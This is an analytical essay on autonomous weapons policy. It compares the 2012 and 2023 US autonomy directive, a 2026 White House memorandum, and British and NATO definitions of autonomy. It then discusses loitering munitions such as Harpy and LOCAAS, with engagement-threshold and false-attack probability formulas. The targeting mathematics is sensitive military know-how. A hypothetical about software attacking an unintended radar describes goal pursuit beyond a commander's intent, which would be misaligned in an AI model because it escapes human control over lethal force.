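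Under the termination rule, a weapon can therefore operate without communications and still have a bounded task. The rule sets no maximum, so the commander decides how tight the bounds are. An order to patrol a strait until morning sets a wide limit, while an order to keep the strait clear sets hardly any. Software can enforce a limit only after someone has translated the commander's intention into coordinates and a time.

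Neither version defines "engagement", which also makes the limits ambiguous. If an engagement begins when a weapon decides to attack, the limits apply to each attack but not clearly to the search between attacks. A reusable armed drone could then make ten brief engagements during a day-long patrol and complete each one within the time limit. If the engagement includes the whole search, the limits also cover the patrol. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but a careful buyer would write the limit on the search into the contract instead of relying on that reading.

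A time limit is also easier to enforce than a geographic one. An onboard clock works under jamming, but a weapon needs to determine its position to detect that it has left its permitted area. Jammers that cut the radio link often interfere with satellite navigation too. Cameras, inertial sensors and terrain maps can provide an estimate of position, but its error may grow during flight. A cautious designer could make the weapon stop once the estimate becomes too uncertain, or shrink the permitted area by the expected error. The directive requires neither, although the tests it requires against realistic countermeasures should expose a weapon that fails to detect that it has left the area.

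The directive also does not describe what termination involves physically. An aircraft can fly home, but a loitering munition may have to ditch, land or blow itself up somewhere harmless. Each choice affects cost, range and the risk to people on the ground, so it belongs in the requirement. The wording about assurance also softened, from testing and training that "ensure" weapons follow the rule in 2012 to testing and training that provide "sufficient confidence" of it in 2023. The newer wording more accurately reflects what testing can establish, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

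### The lost-link sentence that disappeared

The 2012 directive had a rule for lost links that covered semi-autonomous weapons on or integrated with uncrewed platforms. Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon engaged only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. An armed drone could finish an attack that its operator had ordered before the link dropped, but it could not start looking for something else to attack.

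The 2023 version omits this sentence, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have given a public reason. Its news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), attributed the revision to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment, and described the core of the policy as unchanged. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, whose Pentagon office was responsible for the directive, attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Neither explanation covers the removal of this particular sentence, which the drafters may have thought redundant, too restrictive for drones that had to work under jamming, or both.

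The case for redundancy is fairly strong, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon limits it to targets an operator has selected, with or without a link. A drone with a mode for picking new targets after it loses contact is no longer purely semi-autonomous. It would need senior approval unless another exemption applied, such as the one for defending uncrewed vehicles.

The 2023 text is even stricter in one respect. A specific target group can no longer be every tank of one model, so the operator has to choose targets more narrowly before contact is lost.

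The 2023 definitions do not replace the 2012 design requirement. They depend on how people intend to use the weapon, while the 2012 sentence required the weapon to be built so that it would not choose new targets when communications failed. For example, a drone's software might be able to attack any vehicle it recognises, while its manual tells crews to select each one by hand. Its owners could call it semi-autonomous under the 2023 definitions because of the manual, but the 2012 sentence would also have required a safeguard in the drone itself. This could be a lock that prevented the drone from engaging unselected vehicles after it lost the signal, which a tester could check quickly by switching off the radio.

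General clauses replace some of the lost protection. Designers must still minimize the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming or degraded communications. But a programme manager who is short of money or time will find a general duty easier to dispute than an explicit ban.

The ban did not apply to weapons with crews aboard or to autonomous weapons that had passed senior review. Officials could always approve a drone designed to keep searching for targets, so deleting the ban did not newly legalise such drones. It did remove a clear default for the much larger class of weapons that do not go through review.

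### What counts as a failure

Both versions define a failure as an actual or perceived loss of "intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended. The 2023 version adds that, to minimize failures, designers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". They do not have to reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

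The addition is sensible but incomplete. A weapon that never fires hits no civilians, but no army would buy it, and people can die if the defensive gun protecting them doesn't fire. But the sentence makes safety a tradeoff between missing targets and hitting the wrong ones, without stating how much of one error is acceptable to reduce the other.

A designer still has to choose how confident the software must be before it attacks. Suppose the software assigns a probability *p* that an object is a valid target, and let *V* be the value of hitting a valid target and *C* the harm of hitting anything else. On this simple model, attacking is worthwhile if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*C* + *V*). If a wrong attack is as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent, and if it is 99 times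 as bad, 99 percent. The directive rules out never engaging, which corresponds to an infinite *C*, but leaves every other value open.

In practice, the performance requirement may indirectly set the confidence threshold for attacking. If a contract requires a weapon to destroy 80 percent of the targets in a test area, and a 99 percent threshold lets it destroy only 60 percent, engineers can improve the sensor or lower the threshold, which is cheaper. Meeting the requirement by lowering the threshold is much harder if the contract also caps the number of wrong attacks and the test includes plenty of decoys and civilian objects.

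Search area also affects the risk. A recogniser might detect 95 percent of real targets and mistake 5 percent of other objects for targets. About 68 percent of its detections are correct if one object in ten is a real target, but only about 16 percent are correct if one in a hundred is. A weapon that strays from a battlefield into a region full of civilian traffic may therefore become much more dangerous without malfunctioning. Designers therefore have good reason to tie the permitted area to the conditions under which they measured the error rates.

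Because the definition treats a failure as a departure from intended functionality, losing a communications link can be a failure for one weapon and routine for another. If the requirement assumes a continuous link, losing it is a failure, and designers have to limit the consequences. If the requirement calls for operation without communications, the weapon is supposed to perform without the link, so a duty to guard against failures may no longer cover its loss. The buyer then has to specify the safeguards directly.

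### Switching a weapon off and changing its software

Both versions call for interfaces with "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The 2023 version adds that an interface should make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such an interface could have shown the Patriot crew that their order to ready the launchers would lead to a launch.

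The new text also incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles. One of them, "governable", requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Operators can't switch off a weapon that is out of contact, so it must either detect the problem itself or run until a preset limit stops it. Software can detect some problems, such as a failed sensor or a position outside its permitted area. It is much less likely to detect that it has misidentified a bus with high confidence, because it would have to check against the same evidence it misread. The directive doesn't require a recall signal for every autonomous weapon, and only operator-supervised weapons must let people intervene during an engagement.

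The requirement for rapid reprogramming was new in 2023. Tests of any weapon with AI must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its autonomy algorithms on new input data, in addition to the proof of quick correction required for senior review. After a mistaken attack, engineers should therefore be able to correct the rest of the fleet. They cannot correct a munition already in the air without a link, and they may not learn of its mistake if it destroyed itself and sent back no data. A recorder or a brief transmission before impact would help, though the recorder would add weight and the transmission could make the munition easier to detect.

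The same fast update process can stop a weapon from attacking buses or add new kinds of vehicle to its target list. The directive requires another senior review of a previously approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or target sets change substantially. It also requires tests confirming that a software update has not degraded critical safety features. How well these checks work depends on what officials count as substantial, and on whether they are willing to delay an update that troops want quickly.

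### The June 2026 order to revise the directive

The White House's memorandum NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) links the annual review to the rapid advance of AI. Yearly reviews would be a large change for a policy whose first two versions were more than ten years apart, and they could leave contractors designing a weapon under one set of definitions and fielding it under another.

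The memorandum requires AI across the military and intelligence agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines all four words. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". (The memorandum's terms for AI companies are a separate matter.)

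Neither definition limits how far a weapon may go, so a buyer could meet either one with a narrow task or with open-ended optimization. A weapon is steerable if it adopts the objective its owners give it, and its boundedness depends on how much that objective permits. A weapon told to destroy every radar in a country would be perfectly steerable if it did just that.

Controllability is closer to the directive's concern with stopping, but it is hard to apply to a weapon that nobody can monitor. Under a strict reading, a munition out of radio contact is not controllable until contact returns. Under a looser reading, monitoring and correction can happen between missions, or the munition's own software can do them. A drafter of the new directive would have to choose between them, perhaps by requiring preset limits whenever monitoring is impossible.

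The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is plainly desirable for a navigation system, but for target selection it is in tension with the termination rule, under which a weapon that can't stay within its intended constraints has to stop or get new instructions. It also differs from the 2020 principle of reliability, which calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them. These demands would be compatible if robustness meant recognising unfamiliar conditions and breaking off safely, but somebody would have to write that into the requirement.

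The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". It emphasises the chain of command and commanders' accountability, and mentions "appropriate human oversight" only when criticising America's competitors. The omission doesn't repeal the directive's standard, and an update could keep that standard word for word.

As of 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, no public text of an updated directive had been found. The memorandum requires the secretary to issue an update but does not require its publication, so an unreleased version may exist. The latest public text is from January 2023.

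## Levels and definitions of autonomy in American, British and NATO documents

The US directive sorts weapons by who chooses the target rather than by their degree of autonomy. Many other military documents grade autonomy, or define it as an ability to pursue goals. A programme office that wants "more autonomy" could buy quite different machines depending on which document it follows.

### Numbered levels

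The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on remotely controlled machines in the 1970s. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision. At level one the person does everything. At level four the computer suggests a course of action, at level five it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level seven the computer acts first and then reports, and at level ten it ignores the person.

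The Patriot's automatic mode, which fired unless somebody stopped it, was roughly at level six. A landmine would score near the top because it detonates without anyone's input, while software that plans a whole air campaign and then waits for approval would be at level five. The scale measures independence from people, so a machine's level is weak evidence of how goal-directed it is.

Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory devised a scale for uncrewed aircraft that comes closer to measuring goal-directedness. It runs from zero, for a remotely piloted aircraft, to ten, for a fully autonomous one. In the NATO volume that Williams and Scharre edited, Williams describes what people assign the aircraft at each level. At levels three and four, they assign a tactical plan. The aircraft copes with faults and, by level four, changes its flight path when something unexpected happens. At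 level five, a group of aircraft carries out an assigned plan together. From level six, people assign the group a goal instead of a plan. By level eight, the goal is strategic and the aircraft choose "targets of opportunity". Clough's example of an order at this level is "go SCUD hunting", a reference to the ballistic missiles that Iraq launched from trucks in 1991.

Higher levels on Clough's scale combine better planning with more freedom to choose targets, which a buyer might want to keep separate. The scale has no obvious place for an aircraft that plans with the skill of level eight but attacks only a launcher that an operator has picked. According to Williams, defence leaders wanted such scales partly to check whether programmes were meeting their goals for increasing autonomy. A manager whose goal is to reach level eight therefore has a reason to pursue more freedom to choose targets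 along with better planning.

Williams also considers the risks at both ends of Clough's scale. An aircraft at level seven predicts how a battle will develop, and a wrong prediction could lead it to attack friendly troops. An aircraft at level zero may also be unsafe, because a drone needs some autonomy to stop safely, and at this level it cannot even fly home if it loses its link.

A working group set up by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It scores a system on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its surroundings and its independence from people. The same drone can therefore score differently in an empty desert and in a city. Evaluators break the mission into subtasks, score and weight each one, and average the results to get a score for the whole mission.

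Averaging autonomy scores across subtasks can hide the most important fact about a weapon, which is whether it decides for itself when to attack. Suppose a mission consists of searching and attacking, weighted equally, and evaluators score independence in each from zero to ten. A drone that searches alone (8) but needs approval to attack (2) averages 5. A drone whose operator directs the search (2) but which decides for itself when to attack (8) also averages 5. Because the subtask scores distinguish the two drones, a requirement should specify those scores as well as the average.

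Some scales avoid part of this problem. Ryan Proud and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center graded observing, interpreting, deciding and acting separately, each from one to eight. A weapon could then be at level seven for observing but level three for acting, where the computer executes a decision only after a person approves it. A NATO industry group proposed four levels in 2004. The third covers systems whose fixed rules produce "goal-directed reaction and behaviour", and the fourth covers systems that learn and rewrite some of their rules, but only within a set of "inviolate rules". Even a system at the top level can therefore be limited to a bounded task, provided somebody writes the bounds into the rules it cannot change.

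### Why the Defense Science Board wanted to drop levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Department of Defense to stop using levels to define autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many studies of levels that the department had funded and found them unhelpful to designers because they focused on the computer instead of how well the computer and its operator worked together.

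The task force also thought that designers had misread Sheridan. His levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but designers treated them as stages of development, as if a vehicle operated at one level for a whole mission. In practice a drone may navigate by itself while an operator controls its camera and a commander decides whether it should attack, so it operates at several levels at once. The task force found that programmes which used the levels as stages of development produced brittle designs, and that the armed forces needed extra staff to compensate.

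Instead of levels, the task force proposed that designers ask three questions about each system: which tasks to share with the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander; how that division should change during a mission; and what the system would lose for each gain. One trade is between optimality and resilience, because software tuned for expected situations gives more precise results in them but becomes more brittle in others. The framework also allows for bounded tasks, since planning before a mission can include specifying "bounds on actions" and how much authority to delegate.

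The criticism is persuasive as engineering advice, but levels are more useful than the framework for setting policy, because a minister can forbid weapons above level five more easily than a region of a "trade space". Williams grants that simple scales are easy to put into policy and law, although he also finds them ambiguous. Both British and NATO documents still use the term "levels", despite the Board's advice.

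The task force tried to calm fears of uncontrolled machines by pointing out that designers build limits into software, and that a program's information, computing time and algorithms also limit what it can do. These limits constrain a weapon less than a bounded task does. A weapon limited by a slow processor and a short list of targets may still search for those targets across a whole country until its fuel runs out.

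### American definitions built around goals

A year before the Board's report, the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* set out four levels of autonomy. At the third, "human supervised", a system can start actions by itself, but only within the scope of the tasks people have given it. At the fourth, "fully autonomous", it "receives goals from humans and translates them into tasks". People therefore assign tasks at the third level and goals at the fourth. A person may still step in during an emergency at the fourth level, though according to the roadmap there may be significant delays.

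The roadmap also warns that algorithms that are very good at finding optimal solutions to specific problems "may fail, and fail badly" in situations for which nobody programmed them. It says this is because machines cannot step outside a problem and reconsider it in light of what the commander wanted. A hypothetical example is software that seeks the quickest way to destroy the radars in an area. If the enemy withdraws and only an airport's radar is still transmitting, a pilot would probably question the order, but the software might treat that radar as its remaining target.

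The roadmap proposed testing systems against deliberate attempts to make them misbehave and adding strong safeguards. It also called for machines that learn from their surroundings, because programmers cannot foresee every situation. Learning might reduce failures in new situations, but, as the roadmap acknowledged, it makes a machine's behaviour harder to predict. The roadmap also said that, for the foreseeable future, people would keep control of decisions about lethal force and individual targets in uncrewed systems.

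The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) says that an autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" in pursuit of its goals, using what it knows about itself and its surroundings. A system governed by rules that allow no deviation is only automated. This requirement for autonomy is close to a definition of goal-directedness, and it would exclude a munition that dives on the first signal matching its stored list.

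The Board also wrote that autonomy results when somebody delegates a decision to an entity that may act "within specific boundaries". Under this definition, a strongly goal-directed machine can still have a bounded task, but whoever delegates the decision chooses how wide the boundaries are. On the same page, the Board invited readers to imagine networks of smart mines and underwater drones that "blockade and deny the sea surface" while telling fishing boats from warships. Such a blockade has no natural end. The Board also listed intermittent communications among the problems that autonomy could ease, but did not discuss how the boundaries should change when a commander can no longer adjust them.

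### Britain's test of understanding

For years Britain used a much more demanding definition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine publication also known as JDP 0-30.2, reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among courses of action and bring about a desired state. A system that followed a predefined set of rules counted only as automated. The drone Williams described for NATO, which receives only its commander's intent and plans its own mission, comes from an earlier British text with the same definition.

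The doctrine also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". It added that such weapons did not yet exist and probably would not for many years, if ever.

*Shifting definitions* (2018), a briefing from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, argued that Britain's pledge had no effect because it ruled out only weapons that were technologically infeasible, so Britain could give its weapons more and more freedom to find and attack targets without breaking the pledge. A House of Lords committee on AI had already called for a definition "the same, or similar" to the one other countries used. Members of parliament pressed a defence minister to change the British definition, but the government refused.

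The ministry had a reason to define autonomy strictly. Its doctrine noted that manufacturers often call products autonomous when the British military would consider them automated, and a strict definition guards against such marketing. But the doctrine also tied the definition to British policy on autonomous weapons and to Britain's interpretation of international law, and a definition that works for judging manufacturers' claims can work poorly for deciding which weapons to restrain.

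"Understanding" is also difficult to write into a requirement, because a tester would have to decide what behaviour proves it. In 2016 the Defense Science Board listed "understanding intent" among abilities that might become available only in the long term. AI agents can now turn a written objective into a plan and revise the plan, so the British test seems closer to being met than it did, but people could argue indefinitely about whether such an agent understands the objective.

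Officials soon began to loosen the definition. A 2018 British concept note kept the official wording but suggested that it was more useful to treat autonomy as a relative ability to accomplish a task. Article 36 welcomed the change as subtle but significant. The ministry has since archived the 2017 doctrine.

### What JSP 936 asks of British AI projects

The British policy statement of 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, put more weight on what people do than on what a machine understands. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive that turns the policy into rules for projects, uses the phrase "meaningful human control exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". This standard covers existing AI, but like the American phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, it sets no minimum. Each project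 must work out what involvement is appropriate for each use.

JSP 936 also rewrote the definition of an autonomous system, though only for its own purposes. The system no longer has to understand higher-level intent, only to be "capable of acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators". Most of the remaining wording comes from 2017, but where the older text said that an autonomous aircraft's overall activity "will be predictable", the newer one says only that it "may be". Existing planning software could meet the new definition, so if ministers applied that definition to the 2017 pledge, the pledge might begin to rule out weapons that the armed forces want.

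A project must record where people are involved in each agreed use and who is ultimately responsible. If the use changes, the project must re-examine the means of human control. It must also analyse how it divides functions between people and AI in every mode and at every level of autonomy, so that people stay accountable for, and in control of, the system's effects.

The British directive requires measures that "constrain or bound the system's behaviours" in area, time or function, so that the ministry can better quantify the risks. This resembles the American termination rule, under which a weapon must stay within the area and period its commander intended, but the American rule is more specific about what the weapon must do if it cannot stay within those limits. The British requirement covers all AI within the directive's scope, not only weapons. It lets each project choose which kinds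 of limit to impose, so a project could tightly limit a munition's functions but barely limit where it operates.

JSP 936's rules on stopping a system are mostly about what organisations must do. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of use until the right authority has reviewed it. No separate clause requires that an operator be able to switch off a system in the middle of a mission. A project must also demonstrate that its system behaves safely in situations the designers did not plan for. An enemy may have caused such a situation, for example by jamming. In those cases the directive calls for careful thought about whether the system should "fail safe" (stop safely) or "fail operational" (carry on), and leaves the choice to the project.

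The older doctrine was more definite about lost links for drones that return to base. It stated that an aircraft that loses its link may circle, climb, fly home or head for a safe area, and that all armed remotely piloted aircraft have an "assured lost-link procedure". But its definition of unmanned aircraft excluded vehicles whose main purpose was to deliver a warhead and which nobody expected to recover. This would have excluded most loitering munitions, for which lost link raises the hardest questions.

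In ordinary software, engineers can trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that with machine learning they often can't do this at the most detailed stage. A project must then demonstrate that its training method and data together meet the intent of the requirement. It should also justify the performance measures it optimises, and avoid tuning the system to do well only on its training and test data. Under these rules, if a requirement asks for software that protects a convoy and the engineers train it to maximise the number of drones shot down, someone should have to explain why that count is a fair stand-in for protecting the convoy.

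Under the British directive, approval depends on risk. AI in weapons merits "special attention", and the riskiest projects go to senior committees or ministers. The American senior review depends on whether a weapon selects its own targets. A missile that uses AI to recognise a ship its operator has chosen could therefore go to a British minister for approval but not need the American review. Although the British directive uses "must" many times, projects that cannot comply with some of its requirements may adapt them after assessing the added risk.

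### NATO's definition and what it binds

JSP 936 quotes a definition of autonomy that NATO has published. Under this definition, a system is autonomous if it can deal with uncertainty by "independently composing and selecting among different courses of action" to achieve its goals, based on its knowledge and understanding of its circumstances. The wording is too close to the American board's 2016 definition to be a coincidence. NATO's version adds that autonomy ranges from fully manual to fully autonomous in "levels of autonomy", a term the same board had wanted to drop in 2012. It omits the board's point about delegation within boundaries.

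Definitions within NATO differ, however. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body in Germany, describes autonomy as the ability to accomplish a "pre-defined mission" without further human interaction or supervision. Because this description does not require a system to choose among courses of action, a cruise missile flying a programmed route to a fixed target would arguably qualify, although the centre also makes the degree of autonomy depend on abilities such as planning and decision-making.

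The first outcome sought in NATO's autonomy implementation plan is a "shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems", which allies still have to work towards. The plan also calls on allies to field systems that work together, to manage different levels of autonomy, and to exercise regularly with new equipment so that they can deploy it in large numbers. For systems that use AI, the plan applies six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. A Data and AI Review Board is to help put these principles into practice.

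The plan has no means of enforcement and sets no limits on area, time or targets. Members are bound by international law and their own national rules. Britain, for example, applies its own legal and ethical framework to AI it uses abroad, and a responsible officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. Shared standards could still matter a good deal in procurement. The review board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and if allies bought only certified AI, manufacturers would have to design their products to meet the standard.

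### One drone in a valley

Suppose an army wants a drone to find and destroy air defences in a valley, and three firms offer designs. The pattern drone flies a fixed search pattern and dives on the first radar signal that matches one on its stored list. The planning drone works out where radars are likely to be, chooses its own route and order of attack, and changes both when a radar switches off. The approval drone plans the same way but cannot attack until an operator approves the target. The table shows how each text would probably classify them.

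| Text | Pattern drone | Planning drone | Approval drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Autonomous | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2017 | Automated | Not autonomous unless it understands intent | Not autonomous unless it understands intent |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2024 | Automated | Autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| NATO's published definition | Little or no autonomy | High degree of autonomy | Autonomous in planning, not in attacking |
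| JAPCC | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not fully autonomous |

The US directive and the British text of 2024, JSP 936, classify the pattern drone and the approval drone in opposite ways. Under the directive, autonomy depends on who selects the target, so the pattern drone is autonomous because no person selects its target. Under JSP 936, the approval drone is autonomous because it decides on a course of action from a goal, even though a person has the last word. JSP 936 allows for human oversight that "may still be present", so the need for approval does not rule out autonomy.

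*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares official definitions from states and international organisations. It concludes that they focus on different aspects of these weapons and therefore lead to different ways of handling the ethical and legal problems. In the example of the valley drones, a rule based on the American definition would restrain the pattern drone, whose main danger is that it may hit the wrong radar, while a rule based on the British definition would focus more on the planning software, whose main danger is that it may pursue the goal in a way nobody expected.

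The British and NATO definitions, like the classes in the US directive, do not consider the size of the area in which a weapon operates. Limits on area and time appear in separate rules, and NATO's plan contains no such limits.

If jamming cuts its link, the approval drone cannot attack unless the operator has already approved a target. An army that insists on finding new targets under jamming therefore has to buy one of the other two. In the United States, both would need senior review if they were lethal, so the definitions give a buyer no reason to prefer the simpler drone. In Britain, the pattern drone might contain no AI, in which case JSP 936 would not apply to it, though the legal review of new weapons still would. A British buyer in a hurry therefore has some reason to choose the less goal-directed drone, even though no person picks the target for either.

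Governments have argued over the same differences in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 its members endorsed guiding principles affirming that the law of war applies fully to all weapons, including any lethal autonomous ones. NATO has undertaken to align with these principles. In 2018 the advocacy group Article 36 had advised Britain not to rush into a new definition, but to set out what control people must keep when they apply force "in particular places and at particular points in time". Such a rule would cover both the pattern drone and the planning drone, regardless of which one a government called autonomous.

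## Munitions that search an area on their own: Harpy, LOCAAS and Kargu-2

The pattern drone in the valley resembles the Harpy, the radar-hunting munition that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) has sold for decades. People choose a class of target and an area before launch, and the Harpy attacks whatever it finds there that fits, without further input from its crew. This is the simplest way to meet the demand for operation without communications. The American LOCAAS applied the same idea to vehicles, and the Turkish Kargu-2 may have applied it to people. The risk grows as the class becomes harder to recognise and the area gets larger.

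### How Harpy hunts a radar

Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes a complete mission. The crew plans it in a ground control centre, programs each drone and tests its seeker with a radar simulator. A rocket launches the drone from its canister, and it flies through a series of waypoints to its patrol area. There it searches along and across its flight path for radar signals. Its software compares any signal it detects with a stored library of hostile transmitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the drone dives almost vertically and detonates just above the antenna.

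If the radar switches off before Harpy strikes, the drone can abandon its dive and resume circling. It can wait for up to nine hours, according to the think tank CEPA. If no radar appears during the mission, it destroys itself over a designated area. A crew can protect its radar by keeping it off, but the radar then cannot guide missiles, so the attacker achieves much of its aim without hitting anything.

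IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the munition a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". CEPA objects to such descriptions. It accepts that Harpy automates every stage of the attack, but considers its behaviour predictable because the munition cannot learn or change its rules, and attacks only within an area and a range of radio frequencies that an operator has chosen. The disagreement is mostly about the word "autonomous", and the US directive's definition arguably favours IAI's use of it.

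The crew can predict what kind of object Harpy will attack, but not which one or when. A match with the signal library also reveals nothing about the radar's surroundings, because a radar beside a clinic sends out the same signal as one in an empty field. CEPA acknowledges that some risk of collateral damage remains.

### Harop and Mini Harpy

IAI restored operator control in the Harop, a larger version of Harpy. FlightGlobal reports that the Harop carries an electro-optical camera and a satellite link through which an operator can select targets throughout its six-hour flight. It can hit both moving and fixed targets, and its camera can find a radar that has stopped transmitting.

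A camera also makes the operator more useful. Harpy's seeker excludes most civilian objects because few things other than air-defence radars transmit the signals in its library. A camera picks up buses and ambulances as well as missile launchers, so a person or software has to tell them apart. The Harop's operator can do this only while the satellite link works. If jamming cuts the link before the operator has chosen a target, the operator can no longer do so, whereas a Harpy would carry on searching.

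The smaller Mini Harpy combines Harpy's radar homing with camera guidance under an operator's control, according to Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a broader capability, "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types". The IAI website offers the munition as both fully autonomous and man-in-the-loop. If the automatic mode covers targets that transmit nothing, the munition can attack a much wider class of targets than a list of radar signals would allow, and a buyer would need to know how the software recognises them.

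### LOCAAS and the missing operator

The United States tried to build a munition that could find vehicles by itself even if they emitted no radar signals. Lockheed Martin's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a miniature powered munition with a laser radar, which measures an object's shape by timing reflected laser light. Recognition software would then classify the shape as a target or non-target.

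According to an industry briefing slide on the FAS website, LOCAAS was meant to be a "single munition for all ground mobile targets", with a long range and a large search area. It was to identify its target and select a suitable warhead mode. Each munition was to cost $33,000, with a cost per kill two to five times better than existing weapons. An aircraft could carry many of them and attack several missile sites in one flight.

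These goals favour a broad class of target and a broad search. The slide gives no figure for acceptable wrong attacks, though other requirements may have given one. Keeping the price low also discourages adding sensors and radio equipment that could prevent wrong attacks.

Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that LOCAAS, which had no operator, had become the U.S. Air Force's top priority in armament development, but that its future might depend on adding a "man-in-the-loop" capability. Lockheed Martin later tested the munition with a data link to an operator at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes and used its laser radar to search for, identify and report targets. Aerospace News describes how an Air Force operator followed the munition's status and the detected targets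 on a map display, then redirected it to make a simulated attack on a moving vehicle that a separate network was tracking. The link also allowed the munition to serve as a scout, because other systems could use the target information it sent.

Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records that the programme was cancelled. It is unclear how far doubts about autonomous attack contributed to this. They clearly threatened the programme, but the flight test had demonstrated a data link as a remedy. However, a data link adds cost to a munition meant to be cheap, and an enemy can jam it. Budget pressure or competition from other weapons could also explain the cancellation.

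### Search area against wrong attacks

Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology worked out why munitions like LOCAAS are hard to trust over large areas. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) notes that such a munition destroys itself when it attacks, so a wrong attack does harm and also ends the search for the real target. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) extends Jacques's model and gives formulas for each outcome.

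In the simplest case, one real target is at a random place in an area *A*, and the munition sweeps the whole area once. False objects, such as trucks of a similar shape, are scattered at random with an average density *d*. The munition attacks each false object it meets with probability *q*, and recognises the real target with probability *r*. Let *x* = *dqA*, the average number of wrong attacks the munition would make if it could attack without destroying itself and there were no real target.

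After the munition has swept a fraction *s* of the area, the chance that it has not yet attacked a false object is *e*⁻ˣˢ. The real target is equally likely to be at any point in the sweep, so the chance of reaching it is the average of *e*⁻ˣˢ over the whole area, which is (1 − *e*⁻ˣ)/*x*. Multiplying by *r* gives the chance of attacking the real target:

*r*(1 − *e*⁻ˣ)/*x*

The munition attacks nothing if it overlooks the real target and rejects every false object, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)*e*⁻ˣ. Subtracting this and the probability of attacking the real target from 1 gives the probability of a wrong attack. To get the probability of destroying a target, Jacques multiplies the probability of attacking it by a separate probability of a kill.

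The table is for a munition that recognises the real target 90 percent of the time and attacks 5 percent of the false objects it meets, in an area with one false object per 10 square kilometres.

| Area searched (sq km) | Attacks the real target | Attacks a false object | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.6% | 12.6% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 70.8% | 23.1% | 6.1% |
| 200 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 3.7% |
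| 400 | 38.9% | 59.7% | 1.4% |

The recognition software is equally good in every row. Widening the area from 50 to 200 square kilometres raises the chance of a wrong attack from about 13 to 39 percent, because the munition encounters more things it could mistake for a target before it reaches the real one. The wider search also lowers the chance that the munition attacks nothing, so it would score better in a trial that counted only how often the munition found something to attack.

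Since *d*, *q* and *A* matter only through their product, a buyer who wants to search four times the area at the same risk needs software that attacks a quarter of the share of false objects it did before, or terrain with a quarter as many per unit of area. Jacques cites earlier analyses that found the rate of false attacks was the most critical factor in these munitions' success. The rate depends on the place as well as the sensor. Searching the desert for a Scud missile launcher produces far fewer false attacks than searching around a highway intersection for a command van.

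The calculation also assumes that the search area contains a real target. If the intelligence is wrong and there is no target, the chance of a wrong attack is 1 − *e*⁻ˣ, which is 22 percent for 50 square kilometres and 63 percent for 200.

Sending four munitions, each to search a quarter of the 200 square kilometres, raises the chance of attacking the real target from 57 to 80 percent. But three of the four are searching areas with no real target, and the expected number of wrong attacks doubles, from 0.39 to 0.79. Jacques warns that if they all follow the same path instead, they are likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

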